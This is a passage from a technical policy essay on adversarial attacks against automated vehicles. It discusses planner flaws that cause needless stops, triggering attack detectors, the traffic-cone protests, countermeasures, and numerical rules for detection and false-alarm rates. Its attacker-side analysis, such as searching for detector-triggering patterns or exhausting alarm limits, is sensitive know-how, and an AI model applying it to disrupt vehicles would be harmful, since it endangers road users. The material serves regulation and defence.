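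The measurement in step 3 guides the search. If a planner stops whenever a gap is narrower than 2 metres, it will drive whether the gap is 3 metres or 2.1 metres. PlanFuzz reads the numbers inside the code, so it can detect that the 2.1-metre gap is much closer to causing a stop.

#### The nine vulnerabilities

PlanFuzz found nine vulnerabilities in the planners of Autoware and two versions of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Seven can cause a permanent stop, one of them only in some circumstances. An eighth causes an emergency stop, and the ninth prevents a lane change.

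A typical flaw was that the planner kept a fixed safety margin around stationary objects, even those outside the lane. In a narrow lane with objects on both sides, the margins could leave less space than the width of the vehicle, and the planner would then treat an empty lane as blocked.

Wan and colleagues reproduced three of the nine attacks in a simulator with the complete driving software, running each more than ten times. In one of these attacks, the vehicle was still stationary after about 30 minutes. They also drove a real car manually past a cardboard box and a bin beside a marked lane, then ran Autoware on the recordings. Its planner produced a stop decision in every frame, which shows that real sensor data can trigger the flaw, although the car never braked by itself.

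They report no false positives, but that result depends on accepting their invariants. Some of the stops involved a pedestrian standing near a crossing, where a careful human driver might also hesitate. The planners are open-source versions from 2022 or earlier, so the results don't show how many such flaws today's commercial robotaxis have.

#### Fixes and later work

One of the nine vulnerabilities looks like a programming error that a simple patch could probably fix. The other eight come from cautious margins and rules that may also prevent crashes. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink as the vehicle slows, since a slower vehicle needs less room. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, but leave both ideas for future work. Detection would help here only if the vehicle then kept driving, because the attacker's aim is to make it stop.

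Later studies used their own scenarios, so they extend the finding without reproducing the nine cases. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of Apollo for safety faults, not attacks. The researchers ran 20,635 simulated tests and traced 520 hazardous behaviours to 15 causes. At least 156 of the 520 left the vehicle stuck. In one case, the vehicle stopped behind a stationary vehicle near a junction and stayed there, although Apollo's documentation described a way out after a long standstill. The researchers patched four of the 15 causes, and those problems disappeared without apparent side effects, so some over-caution is fairly easy to fix.

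In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged bins, benches, trees and other roadside objects in positions that official guidelines permit. In simulation, Apollo broke 15 of 24 traffic laws, mostly by hesitating or failing to proceed. These failures began with perception errors, so ordinary objects can create false hazards as well as trigger a planner's caution. One arrangement of bins made Apollo read a red light as green, so the same method can cause a crash instead of a stop.

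AI models can be over-cautious too, not just hand-written rules. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), three of eight driving systems, including the end-to-end AI model *Transfuser*, failed to move during some lane changes.

### Setting off the attack detector

An attacker can trigger an attack alarm with evidence of manipulation alone, without making a false hazard look like a real obstacle in the vehicle's path. Suppose a mirror creates a false object that appears in the lidar data but not in the camera image. A vehicle that compares the two may correctly ignore the object and drive on. But if the mismatch also raises an alarm, and every alarm leads to a stop, the comparison itself causes the vehicle to stop.

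A vehicle that correctly dismisses the phantom doesn't need to stop, so the detection requirement doesn't make this outcome inevitable. The danger arises when a rule requires, or a manufacturer programs, the vehicle to stop at every sign of manipulation.

Attackers could learn what to imitate from ordinary sensor conflicts. Yahia and colleagues warn that a simple consistency check could raise false alarms in poor light, when a camera misses a real obstacle that the lidar detects. Highly reflective signs can cause the opposite conflict, because they stand out in a camera image but may return few lidar points.

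Some attacks on sensors could stop a vehicle even if it has no attack detector. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that electromagnetic interference can make a lidar malfunction. EU rules already require a minimal-risk manoeuvre when a failure prevents the vehicle from driving, so disabling an essential sensor may be enough to trigger one. With a detection requirement, attackers could also trigger a stop using patterns or sensor conflicts that leave every sensor working.

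Researchers have mostly tested whether attackers can evade detectors, not whether they can set them off. In the LD3 experiments, for example, the test with a patterned road patch began after the alarm. So nobody can say with much confidence how hard it is to trigger the detectors a manufacturer might use.

The ordinary false alarm rate doesn't show how easily an attacker can trigger a stop, because an attacker can search for a pattern that sets off the detector. Suppose one pattern in 100 does so. If an attacker tries 300 patterns, the chance of finding at least one that works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The attacker can then use that pattern on every vehicle with the same detector. The search requires feedback, which the attacker can get by testing patterns on a similar detector on a computer or by watching how vehicles react.

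### Traffic cones and the reply that anyone can stop a car

Anyone can already stop a car by standing in front of it, which is one argument for dismissing triggered stops. Events in San Francisco in 2023 support this argument. KQED reported that August that an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel had disabled driverless cars in dozens of incidents over several months by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone.

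The protest needed no technical skill, and the group invited others to join. According to Fortune (2023), the group's video told viewers to find a cone, check that the car was empty and place the cone gently on the bonnet. The group complained that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles. Waymo called the protests "vandalism", according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*.

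Mission Local reported that the cars treated cones as signs of an emergency. That is plausible, but neither Waymo nor Cruise answered KQED's questions about why the cones worked. Better perception might not have prevented these stops anyway, because a car with an unexpected object on its bonnet has a fair reason not to drive off.

The methods differ in more than the skill they require, and the table compares them. Its entries are judgements, except for the cost of the mirrors and the results already described. The last row is the least certain because it assumes that someone can find a printed pattern that reliably triggers the detector.

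| Method | Cost | Risk of being traced | How long it works | Vehicles affected | Choice of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in front | None | High: the person stays in view | Until the person leaves | One, plus traffic behind | Slow streets |
| Cone on the bonnet | Almost none | Moderate: cameras may film the person | Until someone removes it | One per cone | Where a car is stopped or very slow |
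| Ordinary roadside objects | Almost none | Low once the person has left | Until someone moves them | Each passing vehicle with the flaw | Depends on the road layout |
| Mirrors | About $60 | Low, though the mirrors remain as evidence | Until someone removes them | Passing vehicles that rely on lidar | A known route with room for mirrors |
| Lidar spoofing | High | Moderate: the equipment must be near the road | While the equipment is running | Usually one at a time | A clear view of the vehicle |
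| Pattern that sets off the detector | Possibly the price of a print | Low once the person has left | Until someone removes it | Each passing vehicle with the same detector | Almost anywhere a camera can see it |

The reply is convincing for a single vehicle on a slow street, where an attacker could do almost as much with a traffic cone as with a printed pattern. It is much weaker for a fast road, because few people would stand in a motorway lane to stop a car, but someone could put up a pattern beside the motorway and leave. Stopping there is also far more dangerous than stopping on a city street.

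Even on slow streets, an attack matters more if it can stop many cars without being set up again. Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at a time in 2023, according to KQED, so stopping half of them with cones would have taken 50 placements. A single pattern might stop every car that passed it. If a robotaxi passes every 10 minutes and each stop lasts 20 minutes, an average of two will be standing there at any time, provided later cars can still reach the spot, and that may be enough to block the street.

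The risk that a detection requirement adds therefore depends on what else can stop the vehicle. If a vehicle's planner stops for boxes beside the road, an attacker has little reason to study its attack detector. Once the manufacturer has fixed that flaw and added checks against phantoms, the detector could become the easiest target. A regulator should account for those improvements when assessing deliberately triggered alarms, since the requirement may remain in force long after today's flaws are fixed.

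### Countermeasures and what they give up

A vehicle can wait for a second piece of evidence before it stops. Yahia and colleagues checked their phantom car with a thermal camera and found no heat where a car should have been. Requiring such corroboration makes it harder for attackers to trigger stops, but it takes time and misses attacks that only one sensor can reveal. Thermal cameras also work less well on hot days, when objects and their surroundings have similar temperatures. Corroboration should apply to stops caused by an attack alarm, not to braking for a possible person or vehicle ahead. Otherwise, a vehicle might not brake for a pedestrian its lidar has detected because its camera can't detect them in the dark.

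An attacker gains much less if the vehicle slows down instead of stopping. Yahia and colleagues suggest reducing speed until later readings resolve a conflict between sensors. Slowing from 50 km/h to 20 km/h for 100 metres delays the vehicle by only about 11 seconds, plus a little for braking and accelerating, whereas a full stop can last many minutes. However, slowing down also exposes the vehicle to the attack for longer.

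An attacker has much less control over where the vehicle ends up if it drives on to a safer place before stopping. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes robotaxis that blocked buses, light rail and streetcars by stopping in travel lanes, and recommends pull-over places that keep lanes and ramps clear. But the vehicle then has to drive further with perception that may be unreliable, and the manoeuvre can fail. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, 103 of the 520 hazardous behaviours were failed emergency pull-overs. In 65 of these, the planner kept changing the planned stopping place, a fault the researchers later fixed. An attacker can also choose a tunnel or narrow street where the vehicle has no safer place to stop.

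#### How a limit on repeated alarms can silence the detector

A manufacturer could limit how often alarms stop the vehicle, for example by having the vehicle ignore all alarms for an hour after three harmless ones. An attacker could then set off three harmless alarms and follow them with an attack that the detector would normally catch. Even if the detector normally catches 90% of attacks per encounter, the vehicle would respond to none until the hour was over. A test that began with no recent alarms would still give a detection rate of 90%.

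A vehicle that learns from its false alarms can have the same weakness even if it has no fixed limit. If REACT weighted an attack's impact of 200 by the probability that the alarm is genuine, it would allow a response with a cost of 10 only when that probability was above 5%. If it estimated the probability as the share of past alarms that were genuine, one genuine alarm and nineteen false ones would put the estimate at exactly 5%, and the vehicle would no longer respond.

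Limiting the vehicle's response is safer than switching off the detector. After repeated alarms, the vehicle could slow down, take another route or ask an operator for help. Once an operator has checked a poster, the vehicle could briefly ignore further alarms from it, unless the poster's appearance changes or another object triggers an alarm. Earlier false alarms should never lead the vehicle to ignore an alarm that coincides with a missing stop sign or a possible collision.

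These measures reduce the problem but can't remove it. An attacker who triggers repeated alarms can cause a long stop if the vehicle eventually goes out of service, or hide a real attack if it eventually ignores them. The choice should depend on the road and the speed. A robotaxi on a quiet street can wait for help at little risk, whereas one on a motorway may need to drive on slowly to the next exit.

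#### Remote confirmation and fleet reports

A remote operator can recognise a harmless poster or cone much better than a simple alarm rule can, but involving one causes delay, and the operator sometimes gives a wrong instruction. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. It requested remote help twice, which made the situation worse, and staff eventually had to come to the car. The incident delayed the trip by more than 10 minutes.

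Attackers could also overload the operators. If each request takes two minutes, one operator can handle 30 an hour. A pattern that generates 40 requests an hour would add 10 vehicles to the queue every hour, and vehicles elsewhere with urgent problems would have to wait too.

After the first alarm, a vehicle can report the location to the rest of the fleet so that the others take a different street until someone has checked the site. This can limit the attack to one stop, but it might also let the attacker close a street to the whole fleet by stopping a single car, so operators should confirm reports quickly and let them expire. Telling the fleet to ignore alarms at that location is riskier, because an attacker could wait for the instruction and then replace the harmless pattern with a dangerous one.

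Fleet reports can also make attackers easier to trace. Once the operator knows where the pattern is, staff can search recordings from vehicles that passed earlier to work out when it appeared and perhaps find footage of the person who put it there. This requires vehicles to keep recordings longer, which means storing more images of people who have done nothing wrong.

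## Setting the detection rate, false-alarm rate and time limit

A rule for the patched stop sign could reasonably require the vehicle to stop at the line in 90% of encounters and allow one false stop per 10,000 hours of driving. Both figures depend on assumptions about attack rates and harm rather than on crash data, because nobody knows how often people attack automated vehicles. Changing one of those assumptions tenfold usually changes the acceptable number of false stops tenfold. The attack rates and harm ratios in the calculations below are illustrative.

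### Fixing the threat model

A detection rate means little unless the rule specifies what the attacker can do. The rule should cover adaptive attacks, because a detector that catches nearly every familiar attack can fail completely against an attacker who knows about the detector.

The rule also needs a limit on patch size, which could be an A4 sheet, since people can print one at home. An A4 sheet covers about 13% of a stop sign 75 centimetres across. This limit is demanding because most guarantees for patch detectors apply to patches covering about 2% of the image. A much larger limit would serve little purpose, since someone who covers most of the sign could steal it instead.

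The number of patches matters as much as their size. A regulator should start by requiring detection of a single patch, because detecting two patches with hardly any false alarms is about as hard as reading the sign correctly despite one patch.

The rule has to cover attackers who want to stop the vehicle as well as those who want to hide signs from it. A test that includes only hidden signs would encourage manufacturers to build oversensitive detectors, which make vehicles easy to stop.

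### Choosing the unit

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean frames raises 36 false alarms an hour if every flagged frame counts as an alarm.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for three flags in a row. If frames were independent, the probability of three consecutive false flags would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. At 36,000 frames an hour, that would give about one false alarm per 28,000 hours.

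However, consecutive frames are not independent. A shiny poster that sets off the detector in one frame looks much the same a tenth of a second later, when a car at 30 mph has moved only 1.3 metres. Let *q* be the chance that the detector also flags the frame after a false flag. The 36 false flags an hour then form 36(1 − *q*) separate runs. A share *q*² of those runs last at least three frames, so there are 36(1 − *q*)*q*² false alarms an hour.

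| Chance that another false flag follows (*q*) | False alarms when three flags in a row are needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent frames) | One per 28,000 hours |
| 10% | One per 3 hours |
| 50% | 4.5 per hour |
| 90% | 2.9 per hour |

At *q* = 50%, the estimate based on independent frames is wrong by a factor of more than 100,000. The rate falls slightly at *q* = 90% only because the same 36 flags form fewer, longer runs.

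While the detector waits for a third flag in a row, 0.2 seconds after the first, the vehicle also travels another 2.7 metres at 30 mph or 7.2 metres at 130 km/h. A vehicle that can detect the stop sign only from 25 metres, and needs 15 metres to stop, has 10 metres in which to raise an alarm, or about seven frames at 30 mph. If its detector flags half of all attacked frames, then even if those frames were independent, it would raise an alarm in 99% of encounters when one flag is enough, but in only 37% when it needs three in a row.

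A regulator should therefore set the detection rate per encounter and the false-alarm rate per hour, and measure both on the complete vehicle. Manufacturers can then decide how many flags to wait for.

Converting a limit per hour to a limit per kilometre depends on the vehicle's average speed. One false alarm per 10,000 hours is one per 300,000 kilometres for a vehicle averaging 30 km/h in a city, but one per million kilometres at 100 km/h. A limit per hour is more convenient here because it can be compared directly with an hourly attack rate.

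If a vehicle passes 20 stop signs an hour and nothing else sets off the detector, a limit of one false alarm per 10,000 hours allows one per 200,000 clean signs. The strictest alarm rule that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2025 wrongly flagged 0.2% of photographs, or one in 500, which is 400 times the allowed rate. However, a photograph is not a whole encounter with a sign, and most of their photographs did not show signs.

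### Setting the time limit

The time available for an alarm depends on how far away the vehicle can normally recognise a clean sign. Let *D* be that distance, *v* the speed, *a* the deceleration and *b* the delay before the brakes take effect. The alarm must come within

*T* = (*D* − *v*²/(2*a*))/*v* − *b*

seconds of the point where the vehicle would have recognised a clean sign. The table gives *T* at 30 mph with an assumed brake delay of 0.2 seconds.

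| Distance at which the vehicle recognises a clean sign | Braking | Time left for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 4 m/s² | None |
| 25 m | 6 m/s² | 0.55 s |
| 32 m | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s |
| 45 m | 4 m/s² | 1.5 s |

With gentle braking, a half-second limit therefore requires the vehicle to recognise clean signs from 32 metres. A vehicle that recognises them only from 25 metres could still comply by approaching at no more than 42 km/h (26 mph) wherever it might meet a stop sign.

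Testers also need to know when to start timing. When a patch hides a sign, the vehicle's error has no visible start, so testers can first drive past a clean sign and note where the vehicle recognises it. If the vehicle hasn't recognised the patched sign by the same place, the harmful error begins there. A manufacturer could exploit this by making the vehicle recognise clean signs late, so the rule should also require every alarm to leave enough room to stop before the line.

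### How many alarms are real

When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false, even with an excellent detector. Suppose a vehicle meets one attack per million hours, detects 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm per 10,000 hours. In a million hours it will raise, on average, 0.99 genuine alarms and 100 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms are genuine.

Raising the detection rate would barely change the share of alarms that are real, because catching every attack would only increase genuine alarms from 0.99 to 1 per million hours. Reducing false alarms to one per million hours would make about half of all alarms real. The share also depends heavily on the attack rate. On a route where someone attacks once per 1,000 hours, the same detector would raise 990 genuine alarms and 100 false ones per million hours, so 91% of its alarms would be real.

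A remote operator who sees 99 false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly. But a detector whose alarms are 99% false can still be worth having if a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary stop.

### Trading missed attacks against unnecessary stops

For the comparison, let *a* now be the number of attacks per hour that would cause a harmful error, *d* the detection rate per encounter, *f* the number of false alarms per hour, and *t* the number of triggered stops per hour. *H* is the average harm from an undetected attack, and *S* is the average harm from a stop. For simplicity, assume that every alarm leads to a stop and that a stop after a genuine alarm does no more harm than any other.

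Without a detector, the expected harm per hour is *aH*. With one, it has three parts:

- Undetected attacks cause *a*(1 − *d*)*H*.
- Stops after detected attacks cause *adS*.
- False alarms and triggered stops cause (*f* + *t*)*S*.

The detector reduces total harm if these parts add up to less than *aH*, which simplifies to

*a*·*d*·(*H* − *S*) > (*f* + *t*)·*S*

The left side is the harm that detection prevents minus the harm from stopping. The right side is the harm from stops that prevented no harm.

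With one attack per million hours, a detection rate of 0.9 and *H* equal to 1,000 times *S*, the left side is 0.000001 × 0.9 × 999*S*, or about 0.0009*S*. False alarms and triggered stops together must therefore stay below about one per 1,100 hours. Changing one input at a time gives these limits:

| Input changed | Highest break-even rate of false and triggered stops |
|---|---|
| None | One per 1,100 hours |
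| Attacks ten times as common | One per 110 hours |
| Attacks ten times as rare | One per 11,000 hours |
| Detection rate 0.99 | One per 1,000 hours |
| Detection rate 0.5 | One per 2,000 hours |
| *H* is 10,000 times *S* | One per 110 hours |
| *H* is 100 times *S* | One per 11,000 hours |
| *H* equals *S* | None allowed |

Of the three settings, the detection rate matters least within the range regulators are likely to consider. Raising it from 90% to 99% is worthwhile only if it adds less than one false stop per 11,000 hours. A manufacturer that achieves the higher rate by making the detector much more sensitive could easily make the vehicle less safe.

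The harm ratio should be checked against the harm that real stops cause. If one unnecessary stop in 50,000 on a city street kills or seriously injures someone, as guessed earlier, a ratio of 1,000 implies that one undetected attack in 50 does too. For a live motorway lane, where the estimate is one stop in 3,100, the same ratio implies about one undetected attack in three. A regulator who finds that implausibly high should use a lower ratio for motorways and allow fewer false stops there.

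*H* must also match how the regulator counts attacks. If *a* includes every patch that someone sticks on a sign, *H* has to be an average over all those patches, including the ones with no effect.

At the break-even rate, the detector does as much harm as good, so a sensible limit is much lower. With the original inputs, a detector that caused one false stop per 10,000 hours and no triggered stops would keep 89% of the benefit of one that never caused an unnecessary stop.

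#### The quantities that attackers control

Attackers can change *a*, *d* and *t* after the regulator has chosen the numbers. If the detector works, they may stop hiding signs. The recorded attack rate then falls, which makes the detector look unnecessary even though it caused the fall. The *a* in the formula is the attack rate without a detector, which a fleet that uses one cannot observe directly.

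Attackers can also lower the detection rate, *d*, by choosing patches that the detector misses. Suppose a detector catches one patch 99% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its average detection rate is about 55%, but an attacker who knows both rates will use only the second patch, so the break-even limit becomes one stop per 10,000 hours. A rule should therefore apply its minimum detection rate to each patch separately.

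The triggered-stop rate is the hardest to predict because one poster can cause many stops. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 vehicles runs continuously, driving 8.76 million hours a year, and a poster stops every fleet vehicle that passes it. If six pass each hour, a poster that stays up for a day causes 144 stops. One such poster a year adds only one stop per 61,000 hours, but one a week adds one per 1,170 hours and uses up nearly the whole break-even allowance. If the fleet responds so that each poster can stop only one vehicle, a poster a week adds one stop per 168,000 hours.

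A regulator can't forecast how many posters people will put up, but it can limit how many vehicles each poster stops.

### Satellite navigation in aircraft

Aviation already has numerical requirements for detecting misleading sensor information. An aircraft's GPS receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position. With a fifth it can detect that one signal is inconsistent with the others, and with a sixth it can usually work out which signal to ignore. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring.

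The US aviation standards body RTCA set requirements for it in its 1991 standard DO-208. For an approach to a runway using GPS for sideways guidance only, they were:

- **Alarm limit:** a position error of 0.3 nautical miles, or about 560 metres.
- **Missed detection:** no more than 0.1%, which means a detection rate of at least 99.9%.
- **False alerts:** no more than 0.002 per hour, or one per 500 hours. A later standard, DO-229, reduced this to about one per 100,000 hours.
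- **Time to alert:** 10 seconds.

The alarm limit is useful for vehicles because it defines which errors matter. A receiver only has to raise an alarm when a faulty signal pushes its position error past the limit. A rule for road vehicles could likewise require no alarm for a patch that doesn't change how the vehicle drives.

Aviation engineers also had to deal with measurements that were not independent. GPS errors at the time changed slowly, over about two minutes, so the engineers treated an hour as 30 independent samples, however often the receiver calculated its position. Dividing the permitted hourly false-alert rate of 0.002 by 30 gives one in 15,000 for each sample. The designer of a vehicle's detector could use the same method, but would first have to measure how long a typical false flag lasts on real roads.

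The 99.9% detection rate is based on satellite faults, which affect a receiver roughly once per 10,000 hours. The aim was to have no more than one undetected fault per 10 million hours, so the receiver could miss one fault in 1,000. If attacks occurred once per million hours, a vehicle could meet the same target by detecting 90% of them.

That match is much less reassuring than it looks. Satellite failures aren't deliberate, so their past rate is a fair guide to the future, but an attacker can strike more often once an attack works. The aviation check also assumes that most signals are genuine. An attacker who forges all of them consistently can move the calculated position without making the signals disagree, so the receiver will raise no alarm.

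The response also differs. A pilot who gets an alert can abandon the approach or use another navigation aid, and the alert is on time if it arrives within 10 seconds. A vehicle approaching the patched stop sign has less than one second. Another aviation practice does transfer well to vehicles. A receiver warns the crew when too few satellites are in view for its integrity check to work, and an automated vehicle could similarly slow down when its attack detector can't work, for example because glare has blinded the camera.

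### False-activation tests for emergency braking

Rules for automatic emergency braking deal with the opposite error, braking when there is no danger. The US standard, FMVSS 127, has to balance avoiding this error against strict requirements for braking when there is danger. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) requires the system to operate at up to 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and to prevent collisions in track tests at up to 100 km/h.

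NHTSA (2024) included two false-activation tests in its final rule. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those that cover trenches at roadworks. In the other, it drives between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. The system may not add more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver in either test. Consumer Reports wanted no unnecessary braking, but NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash.

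That limit suits a brief false activation, but it would miss many unnecessary stops by automated vehicles. A vehicle braking at 2 m/s² from 80 km/h would stop in 11 seconds without exceeding 0.25 g. A rule on attack alarms therefore has to count stops as well as measure how hard the vehicle brakes.

Manufacturers and suppliers objected that two scenarios can't represent real driving, and one industry group pointed out that a car could be programmed to pass them. NHTSA accepted that the tests were only a baseline. It argued that being unable to test every situation is no reason to test none, and that excessive false braking may count as a safety defect even in a car that passes. This is a good argument for accidental causes such as steel plates, which don't adapt to the software. But attackers look for situations the tests left out, so a rule on triggered stops needs testers who search for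 new patterns.

NHTSA also considered requiring manufacturers to record significant braking events instead, such as those that reduce speed by more than 20 km/h. Volkswagen objected that judging whether the braking was justified usually requires camera images, which most current cars can't store. NHTSA did not adopt the idea. EU rules already require automated vehicles to record their minimal-risk manoeuvres, so adding sensor data to those records is a smaller change.

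The standard also shows the risk of setting numbers from the best available result. In 2024 NHTSA supported its no-contact requirement partly with tests of six cars. One of them avoided the vehicle ahead at least once in every required condition, but succeeding once does not establish a reliable rate. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the main compliance date from September 2029 to September 2031. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking.

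#### UN Regulation 152

The UN's rule for cars and vans relies more on explanation than on pass/fail tests. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, a draft that reproduces the UN text, requires the system to avoid emergency braking when no collision is imminent. Manufacturers must explain their strategy and provide evidence for four kinds of situation:

- The car turns at a junction in front of a stationary oncoming vehicle.
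- The vehicle ahead turns off the road.
- A vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle stands just beyond the barrier on a tight bend.
- The car changes lane before a roadworks sign.

The regulation sets no maximum rate of false activations, but it does limit failures to brake properly. Each test has two runs, with one repeat if a run fails. No more than 10% of runs may fail in the vehicle and pedestrian categories, or 20% in the bicycle category. A detection requirement could include a similar allowance, although the US standard requires a car to pass every run.

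The introduction to the original 2020 text, in a copy published by MarkLines, gives a practical standard for false braking, which should not be so common that drivers switch the system off. Passengers in a driverless taxi cannot switch it off, so complaints and lost business would have to discourage false braking instead. The operator might also respond to frequent stops by making the detector less sensitive, which is a good reason to regulate missed attacks and false alarms together.

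Choosing false-alarm scenarios has been difficult even without attackers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan pointed out that the original scenarios came from a rule for heavy vehicles on highways, and that nobody had checked whether they suited light vehicles in cities. In September 2025, France told a UN session that its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports (GlobalAutoRegs, *Improving AEBS Reliability*, 2025). The manufacturers' association replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator.

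A UN working group is now revising the regulation. It plans to investigate false positives, produce a draft in January 2028 and formally submit it that September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS2 informal group status report to GRVA*. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the group's June 2026 meeting dealt with road grip and the timing of collision warnings. A numerical limit on false braking is therefore unlikely to come from this group before late 2028, if it proposes one at all.

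### A model clause for the patched stop sign

The following clause combines these calculations into a rule for one attack. A regulator would need similar clauses, with different numbers, for forged satellite signals or lidar ghosts.

1. This clause applies when a stop sign carries one printed patch no larger than A4 and the vehicle approaches at up to 48 km/h (30 mph). The attacker may know exactly how the vehicle's perception and attack detector work, but can't alter the vehicle or its stored map.
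2. For every patch, the vehicle must stop at the line in at least 90% of encounters, either because it read the sign correctly or because it raised an alarm in time.
3. An alarm is in time if it comes within 0.5 seconds of the point where the vehicle would have recognised a clean sign, and leaves room to stop before the line at no more than 4 m/s².
4. False alarms must cause no more than one unnecessary stop per 10,000 hours of driving.
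5. One object may cause triggered stops by no more than one vehicle in a fleet. Triggered stops must not exceed one per 10,000 hours of the fleet's driving in any month. If they do, the operator must reroute, slow or withdraw vehicles, and must not switch off the detector.
6. Where a stop would leave the vehicle on a railway crossing or in fast-moving traffic, an alarm does not satisfy paragraph 2. The vehicle must read the sign correctly in every encounter, or not drive there.
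7. The vehicle must record the sensor data behind each alarm and the time of the alarm to within 0.1 seconds.

| Number | Reason | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| One A4 patch | Cheap to print; allowing two patches would bring the rule close to a correctness requirement | Attackers commonly use larger or multiple patches |
| 48 km/h | The speed in the stop-sign example | The road has a different approach speed |
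| 90% of encounters | Reaching 99% justifies only one extra false stop per 11,000 hours | Detectors improve without raising more false alarms |
| 0.5 seconds | The time left if the vehicle recognises clean signs from 32 metres | Speed, braking or recognition distance changes |
| 4 m/s² | The EU target for minimal-risk manoeuvres | The regulator accepts harder braking |
| One false stop per 10,000 hours | About a ninth of the break-even rate | Better estimates of attack rates or harm become available |
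| One vehicle per object | Two stopped vehicles may block a street | The street has room to pass several stopped vehicles |
| One triggered stop per 10,000 hours | Keeps false and triggered stops together to 22% of the break-even rate | False alarms become much rarer or more common |
| Every encounter in paragraph 6 | The vehicle has no safe way to respond to an alarm | The road authority provides a safe place to stop |
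| 0.1 seconds | A car at 48 km/h travels 1.3 metres in that time | The time limit changes |

If a patch would otherwise hide the sign every time, the 90% minimum in paragraph 2 is the same as the detection rate in the break-even formula. A stop at the line doesn't count as unnecessary under paragraph 4, because the sign requires it.

The limit in paragraph 5 applies to stops, not alarms, so an operator can meet it by using the first vehicle's report to reroute or slow the other vehicles. Despite the limit, a vehicle must stop at a sign that is on its map but that its camera can't detect.

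Paragraph 6 will be hard to meet with a camera alone. The likely solution is the stored map, which the attacker in paragraph 1 can't change. If a temporary sign isn't on the map, the operator may have to keep vehicles away from the sign until someone adds it.

If attacks turned out to be ten times rarer than assumed, the clause would do more harm than good, because the break-even limit would be one stop per 11,000 hours, while paragraphs 4 and 5 together allow one per 5,000. But the limit would return to about one alarm per 1,100 hours if the vehicle resolved most alarms by slowing down and the average harm per alarm fell to a tenth.

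## Testing whether a vehicle meets the requirement

An assessor can check a vehicle's claimed false-alarm rate fairly directly, because ordinary roads provide a representative sample of ordinary driving. The claimed detection rate is harder to check, because attackers choose their patches and a measured rate holds only for the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

Suppose the vehicle has to meet the model clause for the patched stop sign. It must stop at the line in at least 90% of encounters with every patch, and it may make no more than one unnecessary stop per 10,000 hours. A reasonable test has six steps:

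1. Compare the manufacturer's threat model with the one in the rule, then freeze the software.
2. Attack the perception network and the detector on a computer.
3. Test the whole vehicle in simulation, then on a track with printed patches.
4. Run the detector silently in ordinary driving and count its false alarms.
5. Search for objects that make the vehicle stop needlessly.
6. Monitor the fleet after release, and repeat the relevant steps when something changes.

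The first step is to check whether the manufacturer tested against the attacks the rule covers, which takes an afternoon and can save months. The manufacturer may have tested only against patches covering 2% of the image, or only against attackers who didn't know about the detector. A 99% detection rate from those tests would not show whether the vehicle meets the rule.

### How many trials are enough

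If a vehicle succeeds in a share *p* of encounters, its chance of passing *n* independent runs without a failure is *p*ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a vehicle that only just meets the required success rate should have at most a 5% chance of passing. Showing a rate of at least 90% therefore takes 29 runs without a failure, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%, and showing at least 99% takes 299 runs.

If false alarms occur at a rate of *f* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*fT*). This chance falls to 5% when *fT* is about 3, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a false alarm. If one occurs, the required total rises to about 47,000 hours.

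A test that allows no failures is short, but it rejects many good vehicles. Allowing a few failures in a longer test is fairer:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to show at least 90% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |

The clause applies to each patch separately, so 20 patches at 61 runs each require 1,220 runs. Testing more patches doesn't require a higher confidence level, because the vehicle has to pass with all of them. If any one patch brings the vehicle's success rate below 90%, the vehicle's chance of passing overall is still under 5%. However, testing more patches makes a good vehicle more likely to fail by chance. A vehicle that succeeds in 99% of encounters would pass with all 20 patches only about 62% of the time.

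These figures assume independent runs, but 61 runs on one sunny afternoon with one printed sheet would not be independent. The testers should vary the light, weather, vehicle's position in the lane and printed copy. Under Annex III of the EU's 2022 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the approval authority already chooses the combinations of test parameters.

Test runs cannot establish a detection rate for attacks in general, however many are carried out. Ordinary driving next month will resemble ordinary driving this month, so a sample from one month is evidence about the other, but attacks have no such stable population. Even if the vehicle passes all 299 runs with publicly available patches, an attacker can design another patch to exploit a weakness that those patches missed.

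### Attacking the detector

Testers have to attack the vehicle as a capable attacker would. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that an adaptive attack has to come after the defence is complete. The vehicle's software therefore has to be frozen before the attack.

The testers need the trained networks, the source code, the alarm thresholds and a copy of the system that they can run on their own computers. Working code can save testers a lot of time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) mentions analysts who spent five times as long rebuilding a group of defences as attacking them. Carlini and Wagner could not get code for seven of the ten detectors they tested, even after asking. A manufacturer worried about trade secrets could have the testers work on its premises.

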